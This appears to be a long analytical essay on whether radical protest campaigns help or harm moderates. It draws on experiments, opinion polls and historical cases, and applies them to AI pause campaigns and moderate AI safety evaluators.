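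The moderates in this experiment always took a position on the radicals, so the results don't show whether distancing is better than staying silent. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, moderates who stayed silent gained about 0.14 SD from a radical flank, compared with 0.07 SD for Austrian moderates who endorsed the radicals and 0.48 SD for those who distanced themselves. The studies took place in different countries and used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

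### Real groups and later opinions

Researchers can control everything that participants know about invented groups, but people often already have opinions about real ones. Joly and colleagues tested real groups in June 2023 with 1,698 people in Germany. Participants read a fictional news report about climate activists who protested in a park beside the transport ministry in Berlin, blocked the street next to it, or blocked the street and were attacked by a driver. They then rated the protest and several real groups, including Last Generation and the more moderate Fridays for Future.

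The blockade lowered support for the activists' actions from 8.0 to 5.9 on an 11-point scale, and the version with the attack lowered it to 5.6. Support for their demands did not change significantly, nor did feelings towards Fridays for Future, Last Generation or climate activists in general. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two more experiments in which activists who blockaded and spray-painted property received less support than activists who held a peaceful rally. Disruptive protest thus regularly reduces support for the people who do it, but its effects on other groups are much less consistent.

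Joly and colleagues think that their news report may have been too weak to change impressions formed by years of coverage. Among people who read about the protest in the park, 23% later recalled a blockade that the report had not described. The sample was two-thirds male and leaned left, although the results were similar in most subgroups the researchers checked. With about 570 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.14 SD.

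How well the experiments with invented groups apply to AI depends on the audience. Few voters have heard of any AI safety organisation, so for them an invented group is a reasonable substitute for a real one. A lab employee who has worked with an evaluator for years may respond more like the Germans who already knew Fridays for Future, and one more news report about a protest may barely change their opinion of the evaluator.

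Moderates in AI also look less like protesters than the moderates in these experiments do. The moderate animal rights group held demonstrations outside factory farms, with singing and chanting, so readers could easily see it as part of the same movement as the radicals. An organisation that tests software may not seem like part of a protest movement. In that case, a pause campaign would neither make it look more reasonable by comparison nor harm its reputation.

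Almost all of this evidence comes from answers people gave minutes after reading. *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* analysed 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. Short-term increases in coverage of Last Generation coincided with more support for Fridays for Future in the articles and in comments at left-leaning outlets, but with less support in comments at right-leaning ones. These patterns disappeared over longer periods, which suggests that longer-term effects could differ from immediate ones, although the study is observational. The left-right split also differs from the American experiments, in which party made no difference.

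Non-experimental evidence is also mixed. *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* reports surveys in which awareness of Just Stop Oil's motorway protests was associated with support for Friends of the Earth, although awareness was not randomly assigned. The University of Hamburg's *Study of the month* summarises a 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, which found effects in both directions and concluded that violence makes a negative effect more likely. In the experiments by Simpson and Dasch, violence either helped moderates or made no clear difference. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that participants read neutral descriptions that distinguished the groups, whereas outside an experiment, opponents and hostile newspapers can treat them as one.

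### Experiments on AI messages

Critics argue that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from harm it already does, such as biased decisions. This objection applies to anyone who gives such warnings, whether or not they want a pause. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), the best-known experimental study of warnings about AI, reports three preregistered survey experiments in which 10,800 people saw headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. People were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks but did not reduce concern about present harms.

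This is good evidence that public warnings about extinction don't make people care less about bias or misinformation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result leaves open whether extinction warnings affect institutional agendas, funding or regulators' attention. A legislative committee with time for only one hearing, for example, has to choose between two problems even though people can worry about both. The experiment also tested headlines with a message that many moderates use themselves, so it can't show how a demand to stop development affects those moderates.

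Positive messages about AI can make people less willing to regulate it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology. If a pause campaign prompts companies to publicise the benefits of AI, moderates could lose some of the support the campaign gained them.

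The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely American voters, comes closer to the question of radical flanks. Support for banning local data centres was 57%, but fell to 38% when voters could choose standards instead. Many people who say they want a ban will evidently accept something milder. But this shows how a moderate option affects support for a radical one, not the reverse. To measure a radical flank effect, pollsters would have to ask about the standards with and without mentioning a ban.

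Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, has also planned experiments on AI messages. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, describes tests with about 1,600 people in the United States and Britain, with eight conditions in each country. Participants would read about different dangers, including job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction. The researchers would measure whether participants intend to get involved and whether they take steps such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. No results appear to be public yet.

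These tests would show which messages recruit people, but not whether radicals help moderates. They would also miss small effects. With 1,600 people in each country, a comparison between two messages would involve about 400 people, which is enough to detect only effects of roughly 0.28 SD or larger. The effect Simpson and colleagues found was half that size.

### The missing experiment on a call to pause AI

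No published experiment appears to have shown people a demand to pause AI and then measured their support for testing rules or for moderate safety groups. Researchers could run such an experiment with methods they already use.

The experiment would need five versions of a news article. Four would describe a campaign that demands either published safety tests or a halt to frontier development, and that either marches lawfully or blocks a lab's entrance. The fifth would cover AI without mentioning a campaign, so that researchers could estimate how people would view moderates without one. All participants would then read the same descriptions of a bill requiring tests before release and of an organisation that carries out such tests, and rate how much they support each and how extreme each seems.

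Researchers should also check whether people find the demand for a halt radical, since a majority already say they favour a temporary pause. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) provides two suitable three-item scales, one measuring support for slowing AI development and the other support for banning advanced AI technologies. Using both would show whether a campaign made people more willing to accept moderate rules or just persuaded them to support a halt.

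The outcomes should include actions as well as opinions. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) recorded signatures on real Change.org petitions in a study of 11,418 people's views on AI and automation. Testori (2026), in *Do Words Matter*, measured real donations after people read about climate protests. An AI experiment could let participants sign a petition for the testing bill or donate part of their payment to an evaluation group.

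With about 2,000 people per version, or 10,000 in all, the experiment could detect an effect of about 0.09 SD, which is the estimate for a radical demand with lawful tactics. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had slightly more than 10,000 participants in total. A larger experiment could have some people answer a week later and vary whether the evaluation group criticises the campaign, endorses it or does not mention it.

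A public sample would still leave out AI researchers, who matter most to many moderates. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) shows that researchers can run the same experiment on both groups. About 1,200 AI researchers and members of the public considered whether they would support a company's AI project, with or without safeguards, if they believed its model had subjective experience. The two groups' answers differed significantly, so results from the public are an unreliable guide to how engineers would react to a call for a pause.

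An experiment that split 500 engineers between two versions could detect an effect of about 0.25 standard deviations. It would miss a gain as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found, but could reveal a strong backlash. Officials are harder to recruit in such large numbers, so researchers might ask each one to rate several bills and organisations.

Such a survey could test contrast and guilt by association, but not bargaining pressure. An imaginary campaign poses no risk of a forced halt, so a lab executive's answers would not show what the lab would concede to avoid one.

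## Opinion surveys taken around real campaigns

Surveys can measure how people react to a campaign they have come across in ordinary life. In the most informative design, researchers survey the same people just before and just after a campaign to see whose opinions changed.

### The M25 blockade

Just Stop Oil, a small British group, wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. From November 7 to 11, 2022, its members blockaded the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab knew the dates in advance and had the polling company YouGov question 1,741 people on November 4, and 1,415 of them answered again between November 14 and 21. The analysis appeared in the journal *Nature Sustainability*.

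In its first report on the survey, Social Change Lab found that support for Friends of the Earth, a large environmental organisation with more moderate methods, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Other events that fortnight could have caused the rise, so the researchers also checked whether support grew most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. They found that each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and 0.14 points more identification with it (p = 0.004). Support for climate policies also rose, from an average of 4.28 to 4.49, but it rose slightly less among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil than among others, a difference that could easily be chance.

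The link between awareness and support for Friends of the Earth is small. Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points. At 0.09 points of support per point of awareness, that corresponds to a rise in support of about 0.02 points. Total support rose by 0.06 points, so the campaign would account for about a third of the increase even if the whole association were causal. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) describes the evidence for the flank effect from surveys of real events as very small.

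The survey also found weak evidence of polarisation. Knowing more about Just Stop Oil went with lower support for climate policies among people who felt little connection to Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among people who felt a strong connection. But the pattern was too weak to distinguish from chance in the changes over the fortnight, which are better evidence of cause.

### Objections to the result

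After the blockade, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. About 60% also claimed to have heard of organisations the researchers had invented. A commenter on the online forum where Social Change Lab posted its results suggested that the survey reflected a wish to seem well informed, which might lead people to claim both to know Just Stop Oil and to support Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replied that the survey had described each group in a sentence, and that after so much coverage most people would have known Just Stop Oil was disruptive.

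That reply shows that respondents probably knew what kind of group they were rating, but it does not address exaggeration. The survey's design is a better defence, because someone who always exaggerates does so in both surveys, and the exaggeration cancels out when researchers subtract one answer from the other. It would not cancel out if the first survey made some people keener to seem informed in the second.

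The blockade also coincided with COP27, the United Nations climate summit of November 6 to 18. Social Change Lab accepts that the summit probably explains the rise in support for climate policies, and that it could also have raised overall support for Friends of the Earth. But it argues that following news about the summit should have made people more favourable to climate policies, whereas greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated only with support for Friends of the Earth. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who read a lot of environmental news that fortnight would have come across both groups, and might have warmed to the more familiar one without comparing them.

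Although attitudes changed, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition for Friends of the Earth, donate to it or attend its events. Social Change Lab cites research in which people who identify with a movement become more willing to join and fund it. The commenter who raised the objection also conceded that politicians may respond to opinion polls even if the people polled never act on their opinions. That might be enough for AI moderates, who mainly need public backing for a testing law.

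Social Change Lab also acknowledges that the survey asked about the two groups one after the other, which may have made the difference between them more obvious. Most of the public never encountered the groups this way, so the effect on them may have been smaller.

### Looking for a backlash

Seven months before the M25 blockade, Just Stop Oil and another climate group, Extinction Rebellion, blocked oil depots and refineries. Social Change Lab commissioned three national surveys of about 2,000 people each, on March 29, April 9 and April 19, 2022. In the last survey, 56% of people opposed the protests and 18% supported them. Yet support for Just Stop Oil's goals rose by an estimated 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.10), so a fall of more than 0.03 standard deviations is unlikely. The share of people willing to take part in climate activism rose from 8.7% to 11.3%,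 though this could be chance (p = 0.09 after correcting for the number of questions tested).

People can evidently dislike protesters without turning against their cause, at least over three weeks. But this was a weak test, because Russia's recent invasion of Ukraine dominated the news and 38% of respondents had heard nothing about the protests. The surveys also measured support for the cause, not for moderate organisations.

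Berglund and colleagues looked for a backlash over the whole of Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout, but opinion on new oil and gas licences moved more. In May 2023, more people supported a ban on new licences than opposed it, but by July more opposed it. Most of the change came from Conservative voters. The Conservative government had begun to defend new licences, and a minister called the opposition Labour Party, which wanted a ban, the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025, supporters of a ban were ahead again.

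The researchers doubt that Just Stop Oil caused the dip, because hardly anyone knew what it wanted. In an unrepresentative survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The researchers attribute the dip to the government's arguments, especially about energy independence from Russia. Both explanations could be true, though, because a government can use an unpopular group to discredit a policy even if voters don't know that the group supports it. This would be counter-mobilisation, and a survey that related opinions to people's awareness of the group might not detect it.

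These findings apply better to Stop AI than to PauseAI because Just Stop Oil used radical tactics. Unlike Just Stop Oil, though, neither AI group has a demand that a major party shares. Half of British adults also already supported Friends of the Earth, whereas the public would need to be told what METR does before being polled about it.

### How support for a pause depends on the question

No survey appears to have followed the same people through a pause campaign, but there are many separate polls about AI, and their results vary widely with the question. Polls by the Future of Life Institute (2025) and in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) measured support for a halt. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University, 2026) asked about required safety standards, and also let people choose between stopping, slowing down and other speeds.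 Polls in *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (Rutgers, 2026), *Trump and AI* (2026) and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) made people weigh caution against innovation or competition with China.

| Poll | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
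| Common Dreams, September 2026 | Bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to pause AI and ban superintelligence | 68% in favour |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Four speeds, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Companies must "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favour, 9% opposed |
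| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| Balara, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | Safety or innovation as the priority | 76% safety, 12% innovation |

About two-thirds of Americans accept a pause when it is the only proposal offered, but fewer than half as many choose to stop AI development when they could choose to slow it instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac asked about a milder stop than the one PauseAI proposes, since it would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems.

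People also agree with competing proposals. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them backed both. Campaigners for a halt and evaluators who want testing could both count those people as supporters.

Pollsters can encourage agreement by what they mention first. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey* (2025) asks whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". In the published results, this question comes right after one about whether AI could be dangerous, which gives biological weapons and blackmail as examples.

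In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a more demanding test, a survey of 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Most agreed that "AI requires regulation". They were then shown pairs of invented regulatory proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference is clear, but it decided far fewer choices than a result of 76% to 12% might suggest.

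In the same experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This is bad news for anyone who wants a global treaty, because a worldwide pause would need the participation of the US and China most.

The moderates' position is more popular than a pause in all these polls. The AI Policy Institute found in June 2026 that voters chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever the list of options included them. With 86% already in favour of independent standards, a pause campaign can hardly raise support for them much further. Social Change Lab suspected that concern about climate change in Britain was likewise already too high for protests to raise it much. A campaign could still increase salience, which is how much voters care about AI compared with other issues.

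### Opinion after the big campaigns

Not many polls can show how the pause letter of March 2023 affected opinion. Gallup (2026) has one of the few series that go back that far, which measures whether Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Trust rose gradually from 2023 to 2025, when it reached 31%, then fell to 27% in 2026, still somewhat above its level in 2023 and 2024. The letter did not begin a lasting loss of trust in companies that use AI, although people can trust these companies more and still want a law regulating AI.

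Support for caution was already high by June 2024, when 75% of both Democrats and Republicans favoured a "careful controlled approach" over a race with China, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. About 80% preferred caution on a similar question in the Fox News poll that Balara describes, which was taken in December 2025, two months after the superintelligence statement. The pollsters and wording differed, so the five-point gap is weak evidence that support rose, but support clearly did not collapse after the statement.

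Americans did become gloomier about AI over that period. In March 2026, 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The superintelligence statement came halfway between the two polls. But Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll found that the share of people who had used AI tools to research a topic also rose over those eleven months, from 37% to 51%. Using the tools, news about jobs or the statement may have shaped people's opinions, and the effects can't be separated using these two polls.

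The largest surge of attention came in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned with a public warning about extinction. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that polling by the American firm Blue Rose Research suggested the salience of AI rose more in a week than it had in the past year. AI's importance to voters was already growing quickly. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) had found that it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue's.

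AI had started from a low base, though, ranking 29th of 39 issues in that January poll. In July, only 4% of voters named it as the first or second most important issue facing the country, compared with 45% for the cost of living (Puck, 2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, even though half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. That poll came out on September 16, so it may have missed part of the surge.

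Pollsters also measure salience differently. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that Blue Rose Research found AI to be a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. In Puck's poll, which let people choose only two issues, the environment and climate change came ahead of AI. A person can think AI is very important without putting it in their top two.

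More attention did not noticeably change what people thought of AI. Quinnipiac's question about harm in daily life had the same result in late September as in March, within the usual margin of error (53% against 55%). Pew Research Center found in February that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). An AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults put the figure at 64% in late September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The Quinnipiac comparison is stronger because the other two polls came from different pollsters and Pew let people say they were not sure.

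So there is no sign that public support for moderate rules fell after any of these events, and no good evidence that it rose. A fall of a few points could have gone unnoticed, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about mandatory testing throughout. Even a clear change in September would be hard to attribute to pause campaigns. Senator Sanders proposed his ban five days before the resignation, lab leaders called for slower development days after it, and midterm candidates were already arguing about data centres.

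### Whether the parties are moving apart

British opinion on oil licences shifted when one party's voters followed their leaders, and American opinion on AI could shift the same way. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China will gain an advantage. The AP-NORC poll found that 76% of Democrats but 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too fast.

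The parties differ much less on safety itself. In *Trump and AI*, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences negligible in June 2026, as they had been in its poll two years earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in February and March that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people's place on the left-right scale did not predict their support for regulation.

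The partisan gap on speed may have opened in September, when Trump spoke out, or it may be older. Polls from earlier in the year would show which, if they asked about speed in the same words and reported the results by party. So far, many Republicans have not sided with him on AI. In mid-September, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of how he was handling AI, and 42% were unsure.

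Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI yet. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes a September poll by the New York Times and Siena in which 42% of voters trusted Republicans more on AI and 40% trusted Democrats more. When an AP-NORC poll let people answer that neither party could be trusted to do a good job, 39% chose that answer, and little more than a fifth chose each party. If testing rules become a Democratic cause, moderate AI safety advocates could lose Republican voters who now agree with them, even if those voters have never heard of a pause campaign.

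A survey like the one around the M25 could separate the effect of a campaign from some of these other influences. PauseAI could tell a pollster the date of a large protest in advance, and the pollster could ask the same people about testing rules before and after it. Half of them could answer the questions about testing without mention of the campaign, to avoid prompting a comparison. It would be difficult to find a protest that enough people notice. Social Change Lab chose Just Stop Oil partly because, by April 2022, more than 60% of the British public said they had heard of it. Even so, the group's week on the M25 raised average awareness by only about a fifth of a point.

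## Historical records of money and campaigns, from civil rights to AI safety

A group's financial accounts and grant records show whether anyone paid for its work, which opinion polls don't measure. Haines used such records to study the American civil rights movement, and his findings are still the usual starting point for the claim that radicals help moderates.

### Who paid for the civil rights movement

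Haines's 1984 article covered 1957 to 1970, and his later book went back to 1952. He placed seven organisations on a scale from moderate to radical: the National Urban League, the NAACP, the NAACP's Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). He recorded how much money each received from outsiders.

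The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, according to Morgan. Income for the whole movement grew dramatically during the 1960s, but SNCC and CORE, which adopted Black Power in 1966, received less after 1965. Haines concluded that the militants had made donors more eager to support moderates, whom many white Americans had once considered radical. If militancy had turned white donors against the cause, the moderates should have lost money too.

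The later years support him best. Donors cut off SNCC and CORE while giving more to the Urban League, so they could evidently tell the groups apart and can't have blamed the moderates much for the radicals. The early years support him less, because the moderates' income was already rising in 1957, and students founded SNCC, the most radical group on his scale, in 1960.

Haines also pointed to four laws of 1964 and 1965, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. Congress passed them during a racial crisis, and they met old demands of the NAACP and the Urban League. He took this as a sign that officials chose moderate demands over radical ones. But the Black Panthers, one of the groups whose threat he thought had helped, formed in October 1966, after all four laws had passed. The Watts riot in Los Angeles began five days after President Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act.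 Earlier unrest, such as in Birmingham in 1963, could still have had the effect Haines described.

His income data also have large gaps. Morgan notes that 46% of the figures are estimates or missing. CORE and King's organisation would not disclose their full finances, while the records of moderates such as the NAACP were more complete. The evidence that moderates gained is therefore stronger than the evidence that radicals lost. The data leave out the Panthers and the Black Muslims.

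Several other explanations fit the same figures. Moderates might have received more money anyway, since philanthropy towards social movements had been growing since the early 1950s, according to research by Craig Jenkins and Abigail Halcli cited in *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement*. Donors may also have responded more to the movement's peaceful campaigns, and to seeing police attack protesters, than to fear of militants. Some may have moved their money from CORE to the NAACP as CORE changed, which would be a positive flank effect for the NAACP but would not increase the movement's total income.

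According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organisations working in education and law. A foundation with those preferences would have chosen the moderates even if no one more radical had existed. The preference doesn't explain why the money increased when it did, but alarm about militants might. Letters and minutes in which donors gave their reasons would be better evidence than annual totals.

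An organisation's income can also grow while it gives up part of what it set out to do. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis links a major change in the NAACP's agenda earlier in the century to its biggest funder, the Garland Fund. An AI evaluation group that relied on one foundation could face the same pressure, even though its accounts would look healthy.

Haines's results may also apply only to a particular stage of a movement. Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015), in *Waves of Contention*, find that when the state represses a movement heavily, radicals do not help moderates before or at the peak of activism. Without repression, moderates benefit from distancing themselves from radicals once activism has peaked or the authorities have made concessions. Governments have arrested some AI protesters but have not tried to suppress the movement, so AI looks more like the case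 without repression. It is much harder to say whether AI activism has peaked.

### Armed groups beside peaceful campaigns

Chenoweth and Schock asked whether campaigns achieved their aims, which Haines's income figures can't show. They examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns for independence or a change of government between 1900 and 2006. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result.

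An armed group was also active in the country in 48 of these cases. Of those campaigns, 22 succeeded (46%), compared with 35 of the 58 without an armed group (60%). The difference could be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate 33 percentage points lower with an armed group to one 4 points higher. That range makes a large benefit unlikely. When the researchers controlled for factors including how democratic and powerful each state was, the estimated effect was still negative but never statistically significant.

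Campaigns did worst when they had an armed wing of their own, succeeding in 41% of cases, compared with 53% when the armed group was separate. This is consistent with guilt by association, but the 41% figure is based on only 29 campaigns, and the pattern disappeared once the researchers took other factors into account.

Armed groups may harm peaceful campaigns by reducing turnout. Peaceful campaigns with an armed group alongside them drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for other campaigns in countries of the same size. When Chenoweth and Schock adjusted for turnout, the estimated reduction in a campaign's chance of success from an armed group shrank from about 15 percentage points to 3, although they had turnout figures for only 80 campaigns. They acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, because people in a campaign that fails to attract crowds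 may be more likely to take up arms.

In South Africa, the effect of armed struggle on the unarmed movement depended heavily on the circumstances. In the early 1960s, after the African National Congress formed an armed wing, the government imprisoned the wing's commanders for life and crushed the civil disobedience campaign. The armed wing was also active in the 1980s, when strikes and boycotts had mass support, and white students, churches and foreign governments backed the unarmed movement. Chenoweth and Schock judge that the armed struggle helped slightly in this later period, partly through its symbolic value to protesters.

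Little of this applies directly to AI, where no group campaigning for a halt has an armed wing. Chenoweth and Schock describe an older study that is somewhat more relevant because it covered militancy more broadly. The sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones shared their cause. The moderates Haines studied may therefore have been unusual, or their extra income may have helped them less than he thought.

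### Bill McKibben and fossil fuel divestment

The closest historical match to PauseAI's position is the fossil fuel divestment campaign, which made a radical demand by lawful means. In 2012 the environmental activist Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in Rolling Stone magazine. His organisation, 350.org, urged students to press their universities to sell shares in oil, gas and coal companies. Until then, most climate campaigners had argued for limits on carbon across the whole economy, without naming one industry as the enemy.

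Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied how the fossil-fuel divestment campaign changed the American climate debate, and summarise their results in *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* (The Conversation). They used software to analyse about 42,000 newspaper articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They first tracked mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment (Vox, 2017). They also mapped which people and issues appeared together, and how those links changed from year to year.

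Divestment spread rapidly through the coverage. Over the same period, the previously marginal ideas of carbon taxes and carbon budgets became more prominent, as did "stranded assets", meaning oil and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. The idea of stranded assets expressed much of McKibben's message in financial terms, and it appeared in The Economist, Fortune and Bloomberg. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England soon made this argument too, though it had reached most readers through student activists.

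The divestment campaign achieved little by its own financial measures. After five years, few universities had sold their fossil fuel shares, and the companies' share prices had hardly moved. Schifeling and Hoffman count the campaign as a success because moderate proposals became easier to discuss.

They also report that Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, in which she blamed capitalism itself, had far less influence on the debate, and they suggest that a position can be too extreme to move the mainstream. If that holds for AI, a conditional pause would help moderates more than Stop AI's demand to destroy existing models. But Klein's book came out more than halfway through the period they studied, and McKibben may have had more influence because he had an organisation with organisers on many campuses, rather than because he asked for less.

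More seriously, the analysis has no comparison, because nobody can observe what American newspapers would have printed without McKibben's campaign. The collapse in oil prices in 2014 would have made investors worry about reserves anyway, and governments were preparing for the 2015 Paris climate summit. The central idea was also older than the campaign. Carbon Tracker, a group of financial analysts, had published a report on "unburnable carbon" in 2011, and McKibben's article used its numbers. In that case, a radical helped moderates by making their work famous, not by making them look reasonable by contrast.

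Later scholars have accepted much of the account. Dordi, Krueger and colleagues (2025) call McKibben's framing a "decisive catalyst" for the divestment movement. They cite Schifeling and Hoffman's work among their evidence that the industry's public standing changed, so their assessment is not independent confirmation. It is also more about the growth of the radicals' own movement than about what moderates gained.

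A researcher could repeat the text analysis for AI, with the March 2023 pause letter in place of McKibben's article and "mandatory evaluations" or "licensing" in place of the carbon tax. They would need to check whether those terms were already spreading after ChatGPT's release, before the letter came out. Even a clear rise in their use would not mean that a law was close, since Congress has still not passed a carbon tax.

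### European protests against genetically modified crops

The divestment campaign targeted an old industry, but European activists in the 1990s tried to stop a new one, genetically modified (GM) crops, before it had caused any visible disaster. They succeeded for some years, which is why advocates of an AI pause are interested in the case.

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The protests were mostly small but good at attracting media coverage. Activists dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's offices, and others blocked ships or tore up fields. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients, and the major European chains did so between March 1998 and spring 1999. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved. In June 1999, enough of them refused further approvals that an unofficial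 moratorium began, and the EU tightened its labelling rules.

The people who wanted labels and the people who wanted a ban both won something, but it is difficult to say whether either group needed the other. GM crops arrived in Europe in March 1996, the same month the British government linked mad cow disease to human deaths, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep a year later. Neither event involved GM food, but both made the public more suspicious of food regulators and biotechnology. Green parties also held office in several countries. The mainstream environmental groups kept up their ties with the activists who destroyed crops, so there was little contrast between the two.

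The losers included people whose work resembled that of AI evaluators. Field experiments with genetically modified crops in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000. The moratorium explains part of the decline, since companies had less reason to test crops they couldn't sell. But activists in Britain also attacked fields in a government programme measuring the crops' effects on farmland wildlife. People who wanted the risks measured before any decision about the crops had good reason to see the radicals as a problem.

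An AI pause need not have that effect. Evaluators could go on testing existing models while training stopped, and PauseAI wants them to.

AI campaigners would also find it harder to win as GM campaigners did. Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients at little cost because shoppers got little from them, whereas many people use AI tools every day. A few European governments could delay GM approvals for the whole EU, but they cannot block training runs in California. Governments also did not treat GM crops as a contest with China. Nobody in the anti-GM movement had colleagues at Monsanto whose goodwill they needed, but AI moderates have such colleagues at the labs.

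When pause campaigns began in 2023, they had no allies in high office comparable to Europe's Greens. That disadvantage has shrunk because Senator Sanders's proposal gives them a prominent ally, although not one in government.

### Haines's test applied to AI

Haines's question, applied to AI safety, is whether outside money for moderate work rose after campaigns for a halt appeared. Researchers have to piece together the funding record from announcements by funders and governments.

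| Year | Campaigns for a halt | Money for moderate work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | No organised pause campaign | The FTX Future Fund, a large new donor, collapses in November |
| 2023 | Pause letter in March; PauseAI starts | Britain commits an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute; Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, grants about $46 million for AI safety |
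| 2024 | PauseAI protests in several countries; Stop AI starts | Congress allots up to $10 million to the American safety institute; METR receives $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools large donations |
| 2025 | Superintelligence statement in October | Open Philanthropy offers about $40 million for technical safety research; Britain and its partners start a £15 million alignment fund |

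These amounts can't be added up or turned into a growth rate, because some are grants, some are budgets and some are multi-year pledges. Government money clearly increased from almost nothing, and METR's income also grew. The philanthropic record is less clear, because FTX's collapse removed a major donor four months before the pause letter. A series starting in 2023 would therefore begin at a low point and make later growth look larger than it was.

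The pause campaigners' own budgets were mostly tiny. PauseAI reports receiving about $600,000 since 2023, and Britain's first commitment to its taskforce was roughly 200 times that. If PauseAI had been responsible for 1% of the British money, it would have brought moderates about twice what it has received itself. No one could detect a 1% contribution in these figures, so we can't tell from them whether PauseAI helped raise the money.

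Unlike the organisations Haines studied, the Future of Life Institute doesn't fit at one point on a scale. It received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, far more than most moderate groups will ever have. It has also paid for technical safety research, so some of its money belongs in both columns of the table.

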